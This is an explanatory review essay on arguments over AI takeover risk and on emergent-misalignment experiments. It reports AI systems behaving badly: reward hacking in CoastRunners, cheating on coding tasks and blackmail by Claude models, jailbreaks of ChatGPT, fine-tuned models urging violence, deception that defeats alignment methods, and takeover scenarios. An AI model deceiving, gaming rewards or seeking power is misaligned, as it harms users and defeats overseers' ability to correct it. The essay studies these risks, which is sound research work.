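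Barnett and colleagues do not believe there will be a sharp line between AI that people can control and AI that can destroy them. They compare future systems to Microsoft, which would be hard to switch off but could not take over the world. They expect AI systems to spend time in this middle range, where people will be able to see what goes wrong and correct it. A commenter on *The Problem* adds that if AIs are about as good as humans at a broad range of skills, including all remote jobs, for several years before vastly superhuman AI arrives, the world will be very different by then.

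Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, thinks gradual change is less reassuring than this. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, recalls the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France built after the First World War. In 1940 the German army came through the Ardennes forest, where the French had expected any advance to be slow. German units crossed the border one after another, but France could not rebuild its defences in between. The example is a little unfair to the French, who built the line partly to push a German attack north into the Low Countries, where their own army could meet it. But it does show that a gradual increase in AI's power helps only if people can correct their mistakes faster than the power grows. Barnett and colleagues' argument depends on people being able to do this, and the comparison with Microsoft does not show that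 they can.

An obedient superintelligence could also be strong enough to win, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung fear that it could make a dictator as hard to remove as a misaligned system would be. Such power is not entirely new either. Carlsmith points out that some groups of people could already take over their own countries if they all acted together. An army is the obvious case. Most countries live with this risk because they know a good deal about soldiers, including what they want and when they are likely to refuse orders. Whether people could live with a superintelligence in a similar way depends on how much they can learn about it before it is strong enough to win.

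### What weaker systems can teach

Carlsmith accepts a version of the claim that developers have to get alignment right the first time it really counts, if some AI will ever have a decisive strategic advantage. But he says this does not imply that they cannot learn how to do so beforehand. The astronauts who first landed on the moon had to get it right the first time, and they did, because NASA had learned enough from less dangerous work. AI developers can likewise learn from failures that do not kill everyone, perhaps even from catching an AI attempting a takeover.

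Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, once accused Yudkowsky of equivocating between the two claims. *Irretrievability* partly answers such criticism. Yudkowsky says that people can learn from weaker systems, and denies that he ever wanted to get everything right from theory alone. But he questions whether they can learn enough, and his main examples are two space missions in which very careful engineers did not.

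NASA designed its Viking 1 lander to receive software updates by radio, so that engineers could fix problems after it reached Mars. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its battery, but the update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive repairs, and NASA never regained contact.

NASA lost contact with the Mars Observer in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, built up during 11 months of weightlessness and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA understood the physics and could test equipment on Earth, but no test there could reproduce those 11 months. AI developers understand how language models work internally much less well than NASA understood how its fuel behaved.

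Yudkowsky thinks the gap between test and reality is bound to be large for superintelligence, because a test is safe only if the system could not kill everyone during it. A system that reasons well will know this. Its good behaviour in the test then reveals little about how it would behave if it could kill everyone, just as repaying a ten-dollar loan reveals little about what someone would do with a billion dollars.

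An unexpected failure is far less dangerous when people survive it. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) describes Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. The designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15. The fallout caused many deaths and exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation, but the designers could still correct their calculations afterward.

These cases can't show how likely a first critical try is to fail. Yudkowsky picked missions that failed, while the moon landing succeeded, and Germany also had only one chance to make its plan for invading France work. A commenter on *Irretrievability* suggests treating "first" as a matter of degree. The first rocket to reach orbit faces conditions that no earlier rocket has met, but launching a capsule is hardly a first try if ten of the same design have already carried astronauts safely.

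The same reader gives several reasons for placing superintelligence near the difficult end of that scale. A new model often differs from the last one in many ways at once. Unlike a rocket, it may recognise when it is being tested and behave differently. Even if it is honest throughout testing, it may later change its mind, especially if thousands of copies are making discoveries and arguing with each other. The reader also expects several critical tries, since each generation of AI would help to build the next. This makes the example of ten successive systems more realistic than one in which everything depends on a single launch.

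In a reply he appears to have written, Sam Marks, one of the critics under discussion, accepts that there will be critical tries but expects preparation to improve the odds substantially. Developers can study alignment in weaker systems, make the world harder to attack and get those systems to do useful safety research. How well this works depends on how much time developers have, how well they use it and how closely the weaker systems resemble the stronger ones. In terms of the earlier example, Marks thinks the 5% can fall considerably from one system to the next, while Yudkowsky thinks it starts much higher and that work on weaker systems will not bring it down nearly enough.

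The disagreement is about how much of what we learn from earlier systems carries over to later ones, and *Irretrievability* gives no estimate. One commenter objects that the claim that very little carries over needs more argument, because forecasters can usually learn something from similar past cases. Dung goes further and treats misalignment in present models as evidence about future ones, which makes sense only if a fair amount carries over.

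### Whether anyone can test the case for doom

Barnett and colleagues, who founded the AI company Mechanize, make the more basic complaint that the case for doom cannot be tested at all. They direct it at *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's Nate Soares. According to the book, current training methods will give AI systems strange, unpredictable goals, and the systems will kill everyone once they are powerful enough.

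Barnett and colleagues want the theory to make predictions about present systems that could turn out to be false, though they don't demand an actual hostile superintelligence as proof. In their view, chatbots turned out to be friendly and fairly easy to control, and Yudkowsky and Soares simply replied that friendliness in a system trained to be friendly is poor evidence about its goals. Barnett and colleagues think the same could be said of the friendliness of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The coworker might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe this without specific evidence.

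Yudkowsky and Soares offer some evidence in an online supplement, including blackmail by Claude Opus 4 and frequent cheating on coding tasks by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Barnett and colleagues reply in an essay that such behaviour is rare and looks human rather than alien. This is not very reassuring, because a superintelligent human with selfish preferences could also be a disaster, as a commenter notes under a repost of the essay.

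Another commenter there argues that logic should count as well as experiment. On this view, if someone can describe a way for an AI to deceive its trainers, and present models are merely too weak to carry it out, that is a reason to worry about stronger ones. It is a reason to worry, but it shows only that the danger is possible, which is much weaker than the claim in the book's title.

The cookie analogy also leaves out a difference in capability. A colleague who wanted to poison the office could do it today, but a present-day AI that wanted to take over the world would fail, and if it understood this it would have a reason to wait. Yudkowsky and Barnett should therefore both expect few takeover attempts by weak systems, so the rarity of detected attempts does little to settle their disagreement. This supports the charge that part of the case for doom is untestable for now. But nobody can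 yet test Barnett and colleagues' prediction that release and repair will keep working for systems far stronger than any that exist.

Researchers can test some smaller claims by measuring whether models resist shutdown more as they become more capable, whether they behave differently when they recognise a test, and whether training removes a fault or only hides it. Reassuring results over many generations of models would make MIRI's argument look much weaker, while steadily worsening results would make it hard to keep comparing the models to a generous colleague.

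### How strong the argument needs to be

Thorstad thinks international concern about existential risk from AI needs a correspondingly strong argument, and that instrumental convergence does not provide one. Huw Price, the philosopher who co-wrote the rebuttal to Nature's editorial, would put the burden of proof on the other side. *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) defends the risk-management rule that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Criminal courts apply a similar rule when they require strong proof of guilt, because convicting an innocent person is so bad.

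Price suggests commercial aviation as a rough guide to how safe AI should be. There are about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or about one accident in 10 million flights. Price would treat that rate as an upper limit on the acceptable risk from an AI that could wipe out humanity. Even this limit is not especially strict, because with eight billion people alive, a one-in-10-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 800 expected deaths.

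The obvious objection, known as Pascal's mugging, is that if tiny probabilities matter whenever the stakes are high enough, anyone can block anything by imagining a terrible enough result. Price replies that people should pay attention to who is giving the warning, and that the probabilities experts give for AI are far from tiny. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% if governments do not act, and *The Problem* also quotes Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in AI, as suggesting 10% within 20 years.

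These numbers come partly from the arguments that Thorstad criticises, so they do not independently support those arguments. But Thorstad's criticism would have to be extraordinarily strong to bring the probability below one in 10 million. Thorstad sets out only to show that the arguments fail to prove their conclusion, which is much easier than showing that the conclusion is almost certainly false.

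Price's rule is about the size of a danger, though, and would apply equally to an asteroid. It is a good reason to find out whether releasing a system and repairing it afterwards would still work with a superintelligence, but it is not evidence that this approach would fail. It also doesn't show what people should give up in the meantime. Yudkowsky and Soares want to suspend all efforts to make machines think, a response that Lawfare calls drastic. Judging whether they are right would also require knowing what people would lose by halting and whether the halt would last.

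## Arguments that present harms and catastrophe are connected

Present AI harms and a takeover by a misaligned superintelligence might be connected even if they need different remedies. Researchers have proposed four connections: the two might share a cause, small harms might add up to a catastrophe, work on present harms might help prevent a catastrophe, or that work might make one worse. Each claim needs its own evidence, and someone can accept one and reject the rest.

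### A shared cause

Dung uses two examples to argue for a shared cause. The first is an agent that OpenAI trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. OpenAI rewarded the agent for its score, assuming that a high score would require racing well. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the agent scored more by circling in one spot indefinitely, crashing into a wall and another boat, than it could have by racing. The second example is ChatGPT as of January 2023. It insisted that 47 was larger than 64, and by asking it to pretend, people could get it to make racist remarks or explain how to build a Molotov cocktail.

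Dung has to show that these systems had the wrong goals and did not merely lack skill. Racing normally looks easier than finding the loop, and a weaker agent might have raced properly because it would never have found the loop. Avoiding racist remarks is no harder than writing fluent prose. These are good reasons to think the goals were wrong. Dung also points out that language models do better at arithmetic when the prompt tells them to think step by step, and takes this as a sign that they had the knowledge all along. This reason is weaker, because working step by step also gives a model more computation, much as pencil and paper help a person with long division, so it may add skill as well as reveal it.

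Dung draws five lessons from the examples: misalignment is hard to predict or detect, is hard to remedy, can arise under quite different training methods, makes systems less useful, and is what developers get by default from machine learning. The examples support some of these lessons better than others. OpenAI did not foresee that the boat would go round in circles, and it could not stop ChatGPT from misbehaving even though it had strong commercial reasons to. But the boat's circling was easy to notice. Dung imagines a case that would be harder to spot, in which targets are placed so that the agent scores best by finishing the race slowly, which would look like a lack of skill. That could easily happen, but it didn't happen here. The two examples also can't show that misalignment is the default, since Dung picked both because they had gone wrong. Dung grants that other systems might turn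 out differently.

The inference to future systems is strongest where Dung can explain why a fault would get worse as systems become more capable. OpenAI trained ChatGPT partly with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. This rewards answers that raters believe, whether or not they are true. That matters little while raters can spot the mistakes. But if a future system writes scientific papers that no rater can properly check, a persuasive error may earn as much reward as a discovery. Game-playing agents have a similar problem, because a more skilful agent is better at finding loopholes in the scoring rules.

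Dung also gives two reasons to expect less trouble. ChatGPT misbehaved partly because it generalised badly from its ratings, and a more capable model might learn the intended behaviour more thoroughly. Companies also have less reason to release a misaligned system if its misalignment makes it less useful. Barnett and colleagues would add that OpenAI's models have become easier to control over several generations. Dung's two snapshots cannot show which effects are stronger. To find out, researchers would have to measure the same faults in successive models, on tasks that people can still check.

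Dung's gravest predictions, that a superintelligence might resist correction or fake good behaviour until it could take over, depend on instrumental convergence and not on the two examples, so Thorstad's objections apply to them in full. But if these predictions are right, a system that faked good behaviour would look useful, and companies would lose one reason to hold it back. The examples do support the weaker claim that developers who use similar methods on stronger systems should expect to get some of the goals wrong.

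Even this smaller claim links only some present harms to superintelligence. If Grok gave out addresses because of xAI's choices rather than misalignment, better methods for giving AI systems the right goals would not have helped the people affected unless xAI had first decided to protect them.

### Small harms that add up

The philosopher Toby Ord describes an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event, not a combination of events that is bad in total. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) argues that this leaves out a gradual route. Under its "decisive hypothesis", a superintelligence causes the catastrophe in one abrupt, large-scale event. Under its "accumulative hypothesis", smaller disruptions gradually make society less resilient until some trigger causes an unrecoverable collapse.

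In a decisive catastrophe, one system extends its reach into every area and gains power with each step. In an accumulative one, many ordinary systems cause problems in particular sectors, and these problems slowly make each other worse. This second route requires neither superintelligence nor a system with its own goal. If Kasirzadeh is right, privacy leaks and disinformation could be among the causes of a catastrophe, rather than merely resembling its early stages.

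Kasirzadeh illustrates how present harms could lead to catastrophe with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, deepfakes have made rational public debate almost impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then a cyberattack cuts power across three continents. A healthier society might have survived the attack, but in this one the already unstable financial markets collapse. Years of disinformation have left people too divided to restore order, governments are too busy at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

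It is less clear why this society could never recover. Kasirzadeh answers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity by arguing that the modern world is much more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread quickly, but it did not cause a permanent collapse. Even in the scenario, irreversible collapse is only a possibility. Sienicki and Sienicki demand a separate explanation of why survivors would fail to rebuild, and this scenario needs one as much as a sudden disaster does. Kasirzadeh calls for computer simulations of how the harms interact, which could at least show what the collapse depends on.

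Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, offers the 2010 Flash Crash as a precedent. Trading firms had spent years handing decisions to algorithms. Then one large sell order and the algorithms' reactions to it wiped almost $1 trillion off the value of American shares. The crash is a real example of slow adoption followed by sudden failure, but the market rebounded within half an hour, so it is a poor precedent for permanent loss. Chin does not assign a probability to any of the paths to catastrophe.

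*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) has a better explanation of why people might never recover. Economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or boycotting companies. But Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that institutions need people as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. Someone can buy a cup of coffee because other people earn a living by growing and selling it, and can pay for it because somebody needs the buyer's work. When they wrote, labour had received about 60% of US GDP for over a century, and consumer spending made up about 70% of GDP.

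If AI could do nearly all work more cheaply, most income would no longer go to workers, and companies would have less reason to make what ordinary people want. Governments might also have less reason to do what citizens want. States that live on oil revenue need less from their citizens and can ignore them more easily. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies could become like that too, and if it had automated its army and police, it would no longer depend on soldiers and police officers to obey orders.

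This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, which is why Kulveit and colleagues think that aligning individual systems is not enough. In the milder version of the scenario, people are richer than ever but have little say in how the economy develops. In the harsher version, AI systems outcompete people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities.

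Kulveit and colleagues argue that people may fail to stop their loss of influence to AI even if they notice it, because a remedy in one area can make them weaker in another. For example, a government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. That would prevent poverty, but citizens would then depend for their living on a state that no longer needed them. Companies that profit from AI would also use their money to influence politics and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades.

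This argument assumes that AI can replace people in almost every role. The oil states show that governments can become less accountable when they need less from their citizens, but even those governments need human officials and soldiers. Institutions that do not rely on people have no precedent, as Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge.

Present privacy harms could start one such path, though the evidence for each step is weaker than for the one before. People might stop criticising their government online because a language model could cheaply identify them. They might ask AI assistants for news and advice instead, and whoever runs the assistants might begin to slant the answers. Officials would then hear fewer complaints, voters would agree on fewer facts, and bad policies would last longer.

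| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Language models make anonymous critics easier to identify | Fairly strong, from the experiments by Lermen and colleagues |
| People who expect surveillance censor themselves | Moderate. Kasirzadeh cites several studies, including qualitative research in Uganda and Zimbabwe, but they concern surveillance, not exposure by chatbots |
| People come to depend on AI for news, advice and company | Partial. Kulveit and colleagues note that a growing number of people describe AI models as close friends, but do not measure how dependent they are |
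| Companies or governments use this dependence to manipulate opinion | Mostly by analogy with advertising, propaganda and addictive social media |
| Society gets worse at noticing and correcting its mistakes | Indirect. Oil states suggest that governments can become less accountable |
| The damage is permanent | None beyond theoretical argument |

Some of this evidence also suggests that societies can still correct their mistakes. Many governments eventually restricted smoking and cigarette advertising, even though the tobacco industry had shaped policy and culture for decades. People who censor themselves online may still vote in a secret ballot. For the path to end in catastrophe, AI would also have to weaken most of these other ways of correcting mistakes.

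*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička 2026) makes a broader version of this objection. Jedlička argues that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe feedback that makes the risks worse, but not feedback that holds them back. They show societies sliding towards disaster with no serious opposition, whereas people have usually fought over new technologies and changed how they developed. People may also act on what they expect. Customers who wrongly believe that a bank is about to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money, and people who expect AI to take away their power might revolt long before it does. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a "social singularity".

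Jedlička's complaint is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss resistance and give reasons why it might fail. It is fairer to Kasirzadeh, who mentions citizens resisting surveillance mainly as something that provokes governments into more surveillance, though Kasirzadeh's account allows for partial recoveries. Opposition might stop people from losing control, but a violent struggle over AI could also be one more shock to a fragile society. The possibility of opposition still makes the gradual scenarios harder to predict and weakens any claim that they will happen by default.

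### Tools and laws that could carry over

In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Casper argues that work on present AI problems will help with larger ones. Safe self-driving cars need techniques for detecting unusual situations and handling them reliably. Good recommendation systems have to infer what people really want, which often differs from what they click on. Discriminatory AI and fake images call for laws that define harm and let victims seek redress. Casper finds it very hard to imagine solving these problems without producing tools and rules that people could later adapt for higher stakes. Even the bureaucracy that comes with such rules could be useful, because it would make risky systems harder to release.

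Some transfer of this kind has already happened. Kasirzadeh points out that researchers first developed interpretable models to deal with social risks such as bias, and that work on the inner mechanisms of AI systems is now useful to people who worry about existential risk. But a system that hides its faults and resists correction is the hard test for Casper's argument. Unlike a car's software, a misaligned superintelligence might try to make a dangerous situation look normal, and a detector built for the car could then miss the danger.

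The methods developers use to make chatbots behave face the same difficulty. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven ways of aligning AI and asked which conditions could make each one fail. For example, a method could fail if a system starts pretending to be aligned early in its development, or if the method is so expensive or reduces performance so much that developers won't use it.

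| Method | How it works | Could it cope with early deception? | Would developers accept the cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | People rate the system's answers | No | Yes |
| AI feedback | Another AI rates the answers, following written principles | No | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger system | No | Yes |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter internal patterns linked to traits such as honesty | No | Yes |
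| Debate | Two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge | Yes | Unclear |
| Scientist AI | Developers build a system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | Yes | No |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AI systems, then trains them on the results | Unclear | No |

"No" in the third column means that deception might defeat the method, not that it certainly would. The entry for iterated amplification is unclear because Dung and Mai's table is inconsistent with their text. They call these theoretical judgements exploratory, and experiments could overturn them. For now, though, none of the methods that might cope with deception is clearly cheap enough to use, and the cheap ones are mostly those that developers already rely on.

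A method can work well on a present problem and still fail to transfer to superintelligence. For example, RLHF can train a model to keep addresses private because raters can easily notice an address in an answer and mark the answer down. But a system that understood what the raters were looking for could give them harmless answers while keeping some other goal.

Many laws depend on people still being in charge after the harm occurs, although they don't depend on fooling or persuading the system. A right to sue may help someone whose address a chatbot has published, but it would be no use after a superintelligence had taken over. Rules that apply before release, such as a duty to let outsiders audit a new model or a power to delay its launch, should carry over better to superintelligence. Even if nobody yet knew how to align the system, these rules could give researchers more time to find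 out. Auditors would still have to find the fault, and the rules would do little about a company that ignored them.

Casper's argument is stronger for accumulative risk, where there may be no single opponent trying to defeat the safeguards. Privacy laws could interrupt the path from exposure to self-censorship, and rules about manipulation could interrupt a later step. Kasirzadeh recommends central control of the most advanced AI to guard against a decisive catastrophe, but for an accumulative one recommends a network of bodies that watch particular sectors and share what they find. Agencies that already deal with privacy or discrimination could join that network, but they would have to look at how harms combine as well as whether each product breaks a rule.

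*What Is AI Safety? (2025)* argues that people should judge all efforts to prevent AI harms, including work on bias, misinformation and privacy, on their merits and without arbitrary distinctions. That seems right, and Casper also stresses that present problems matter for their own sake. A tool that protects people's addresses is worth having even if it never helps with superintelligence. But if someone wants to use it for that purpose, it is not arbitrary to ask whether it would still work on a system that hides its faults.

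### Safety work that postpones failure

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, argue that safety measures can make a catastrophe worse. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to help her climb higher. Chalk will not prevent the fall, so it is better to refuse and let her break a few bones now than to help her reach a height from which the fall would kill her. AI might be similar if safety measures prevent failures only until it becomes more powerful.

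Their argument has four premises:

- Certain Failure: a safety failure will happen.
- Getting Worse: the more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
- Comparison: with safety measures, we should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails than without them.
- Common Decency: if we expect something to make things go worse, we should not do it.

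Cappelen and colleagues define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. Most present AI harms, such as a leaked address, do not count. Fixing a leak matters to their argument only if it affects how powerful AI will be when it first kills 10,000 people. It might, because AI that seems safe could attract more funding, as they point out. Dung's observation that misaligned systems are less useful supports this, since a company that fixes its chatbot's faults can sell it more widely. But Cappelen and colleagues do not estimate the size of this effect, and for something like address privacy it may be tiny.

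#### Dropping Certain Failure

People who reject the first premise have to believe that safety can improve faster than the danger grows. Suppose a safety measure delays the first failure until AI is stronger, so that the failure would kill a million people instead of 10,000. If failure is certain either way, the measure results in 990,000 more deaths. If the measure also cuts the chance of ever having a failure to less than 1%, it saves lives on average. If the later failure would kill all eight billion people, that chance would have to be below about one in 800,000 for the measure to save lives on average.

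Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that safety can become nearly perfect. First, every safeguard depends on fallible people or devices, such as programmers, regulators and off switches, which they call bottlenecks. Second, near-perfect safety requires increasingly precise control, while causing damage requires no precision. Third, even if AI became equally good at protecting people and at harming them, the balance between the two would fluctuate. Protection might usually prevail, but as both abilities grew, a lapse would allow more and more damage.

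Dung and Mai cite the point about bottlenecks but conclude, more hopefully, that developers should combine several imperfect methods. If ten methods each fail 10% of the time, independently, all ten will fail at once only once in 10 billion times. If they always fail together, the chance is still 10%. RLHF, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training share most of their weaknesses, so using all three would help much less than if they failed independently. Certain Failure is therefore more plausible if developers stick to their present methods than if they find some that fail for different reasons.

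#### Dropping Getting Worse

A more powerful system's first failure might not be worse if people could limit the damage. Cappelen and colleagues think that limiting it would run into the same three obstacles as preventing it, and that undoing harm is often harder than avoiding it. But they concede that some AI safety measures could both make failure less likely and reduce the damage, and that their argument does not count against those. In the climbing analogy, handles fixed to the rock would make the climber less likely to fall and would also let her slow a fall by grabbing them, so she might climb higher and still be better off.

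The premise also assumes that the first failure is a good guide to everything that follows. Cappelen and colleagues test this assumption with the example of a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and finally a city of 400,000. If someone can save only the village, doing so makes the first attack larger, because it now hits the town, but reduces total deaths from 432,000 to 430,000. They present this as a challenge to the Comparison premise, but it seems to be a better objection to Getting Worse, because the first attack does become larger, as Comparison predicts, and the outcome is still better.

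They reply that an AI catastrophe, unlike the later attacks, is not certain, and that losing the village might lead the town to protect itself. This reply exposes a weakness in the climbing story, where a climber who falls ends up on the ground, probably too injured to continue. After an AI disaster, developers would still have their chips, data and methods, and could carry on from nearly the same point. An early disaster therefore helps only if people respond by stopping development or making later systems safer.

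Yet when others suggest that people could learn from failures, Cappelen and colleagues object that people would probably learn too slowly. If so, allowing an early disaster achieves little, whereas if people do learn quickly, later failure is less certain. A disaster might still help by frightening governments into banning dangerous AI, even if nobody learned how to make it safe, but governments could also ban it before 10,000 people died.

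#### Dropping Comparison or Common Decency

A ban would also make the Comparison premise false. A commenter on a LessWrong post of the abstract, titled *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon*, objects that the main safety measure people are arguing for is a pause or halt. The commenter had only skimmed the paper, but the objection is good. Unlike chalk, a halt stops the climber from going any higher. Cappelen and colleagues may not disagree, since they list bans on certain AI research and hardware restrictions among the policies that could follow from their argument.

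They think rejecting Common Decency would be a desperate way to escape the conclusion. They acknowledge that some moral philosophers reject it as a general rule, for instance because people should sometimes keep a promise even when they expect a worse result. A company whose chatbot exposes people's addresses might have a similar duty to them. It would be strange to tell someone with a stalker that their address must stay online because fixing the leak might help sell more powerful AI in ten years.

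Comparison is still the most doubtful premise for present harms, and whether it holds depends on the particular fix. A filter that makes a chatbot more acceptable to customers could speed up development a little. The audits and paperwork that Casper hopes for would probably slow it down.

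## Experiments on whether narrow faults spread

Dung's case for a shared cause rests on two systems that had already gone wrong. Since 2025, researchers have tested the idea more directly by training one narrow fault into a well-behaved language model and then asking it about unrelated subjects. If the fault spreads, small faults and broad misalignment probably depend on some of the same mechanisms in the model. If it doesn't, a chatbot that is careless with addresses may behave well in every other respect.

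### The insecure code experiment

Betley and colleagues began this line of work in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models, meaning they trained the finished models further on a small set of examples, in this case about 6,000 samples of code with security holes. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also began to give disturbing answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that GPT-4o told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a quick way to get cash, and advocated wiping out humanity.

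As a control, Betley and colleagues trained other models on nearly identical vulnerable code, but with requests that presented it as material for a security course. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared, so the code alone cannot explain it. The original examples portrayed an assistant that puts security holes into a program for a user who never asked for them, while the control examples portrayed one that helps a teacher.

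The size of the effect depends heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that in the original experiment 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected, but only 6% on 48 questions that they had registered in advance. The lower figure is the safer guide, since nobody could have picked those 48 for their striking answers. In most such studies, another language model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and, to exclude gibberish, at least 50 or so for coherence.

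Domingues and colleagues built a stricter test. They removed test questions on the same subject as the training, because a model trained on bad medical advice that keeps giving bad medical advice has only learned what it was taught. They also compared nearly every faulty model with one trained on good answers to the same prompts. Across eight models and 13 training datasets, the models trained on good answers barely changed, which is strong evidence that the content of the bad answers causes the spread. But two faulty models with the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways, so the rate alone can hide whether a model has become more deceptive, discriminatory or hostile to people.

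### A bad character already in the model

The leading explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens the model's existing representation of a malicious or sarcastic character, which then shows up in every subject. A language model learns from its original training text how many kinds of people and fictional characters write, and the developer's later training makes it write mostly as one of them, the helpful assistant. Examples of an assistant that sabotages its user's code fit a malicious or sarcastic character better than a helpful one, so fine-tuning on them would strengthen that character.

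Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found evidence for this inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. One feature, which they called a "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. The model became more misaligned when they strengthened this feature and less misaligned when they weakened it.

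Nadaf asked whether the bad character is present before any harmful training. Nadaf gave a 14-billion-parameter model the same text twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as carefully cautious. Because the text was identical, any difference in the model's activity should reflect the speaker described. Nadaf did this for four unrelated subjects and found that the differences lay along much the same few directions each time. The overlap was 0.51, on a scale where 1 means identical, compared with less than 0.001 for random directions.

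Nadaf then blocked those directions throughout fine-tuning on bad data, which reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Blocking the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the first set of directions to the original model, which had received no harmful training, made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

This is the best evidence so far that a narrow fault and broad misalignment share machinery, but it has two weaknesses. First, blocking the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow fault. We would expect that if both need the same machinery, but also if the intervention made the model unable to play any bad character. Second, the course-material control did not work in this smaller model. After training on insecure code, 1.8% to 5.2% of its answers were misaligned, against 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the same code presented as educational,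 so the harmless framing did more damage, if anything. Nadaf did find that the first step of training on insecure code pushed the model slightly harder towards misaligned answers, but the difference was not noticeable in the answers themselves.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tried to control misalignment with single features in four other models. In Google's Gemma 3 27B, they strengthened a feature that responds to attempts to talk an assistant into an "evil" mode. This made 62% of the model's answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on harmful advice. In models that were already misaligned, adjusting one feature could reduce the rate to about 1%. Only a fifth of the features the team had picked as suspicious caused misalignment when strengthened, though random features caused almost none.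 Some of the features that were best at causing misalignment were poor at removing it, so it can probably arise in more than one way.

The same team searched a million web documents for the origins of the villain character. The documents that most strongly activated the harmful features were about villains, domination and similar themes. Fine-tuning a model on these documents did not reliably misalign it, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. Training on text about villains therefore seems not to be enough. The model may have to be trained to answer as one, although the phrasing typical of model-written text could also explain the difference.

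### Models that do harm and describe themselves as aligned

If fine-tuning gave a model one consistent misaligned persona, the model should describe itself as misaligned. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) tested this in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*. They fine-tuned one model on six kinds of bad data, then showed it descriptions of an aligned AI and a misaligned one and asked which it resembled.

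Models trained on bad medical, financial or extreme sports advice chose the misaligned AI in at least 96% of trials. Models trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice chose the aligned one every time, but they still gave harmful answers. In ten attempts at each test question, for example, the legal model gave at least one harmful answer to 92% of the questions. When the researchers showed the insecure code model one of its own answers beside an alternative, it identified 97% of its mildest answers as its own but only 14% of its most harmful ones.

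A developer who relied on asking models about themselves would have passed three of these six models. That matters for superintelligence because one of the main fears is a system that hides its faults, but these results don't require any intention to hide. In a preliminary analysis, Weckauff and colleagues found that harmful behaviour and self-description correspond to nearly independent directions in the model's activity, so training can change one and leave the other mostly unchanged. The model is then wrong about itself, which is a problem for monitoring.

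### Rival explanations

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) suggests that fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct. Models from four families answered 30 moral questions while playing 100 different people, ten times each. GPT-4o chose the ends of the rating scale 19% of the time before training on insecure code and 73% of the time afterwards, and its answers to the same question in the same role became less stable. A loss of general ability does not explain this, since none of the models got detectably worse at a standard knowledge test.

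However, much of the change seems to be an ordinary side effect of fine-tuning. Training on secure code raised the share of GPT-4o's answers that were extreme to 48%. Across the four families, the measure of stability fell by 60% after secure code and 75% after insecure code. Costa and Vicente present collapse as an addition to the persona account, and on these numbers it looks like a modest one. Which effect dominates would still matter, because a steady bad character is closer to the goal-directed system that MIRI fears than a model whose answers have become erratic is. The Hot Mess experiments also bear on this distinction.

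*Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) poses a more serious challenge, because it reports broad misalignment caused by training data that contained nothing harmful. The researchers fine-tuned a model on wrong answers to mathematics problems. The model then gave misaligned replies to 4% of unrelated questions when the training answers were mildly wrong, and to over 60% when they were the most absurd. After training, the model wrote out wrong answers but still assigned the right ones a higher probability in multiple-choice tests. The researchers think this conflict between what a model asserts and what it still represents as true causes the misalignment.

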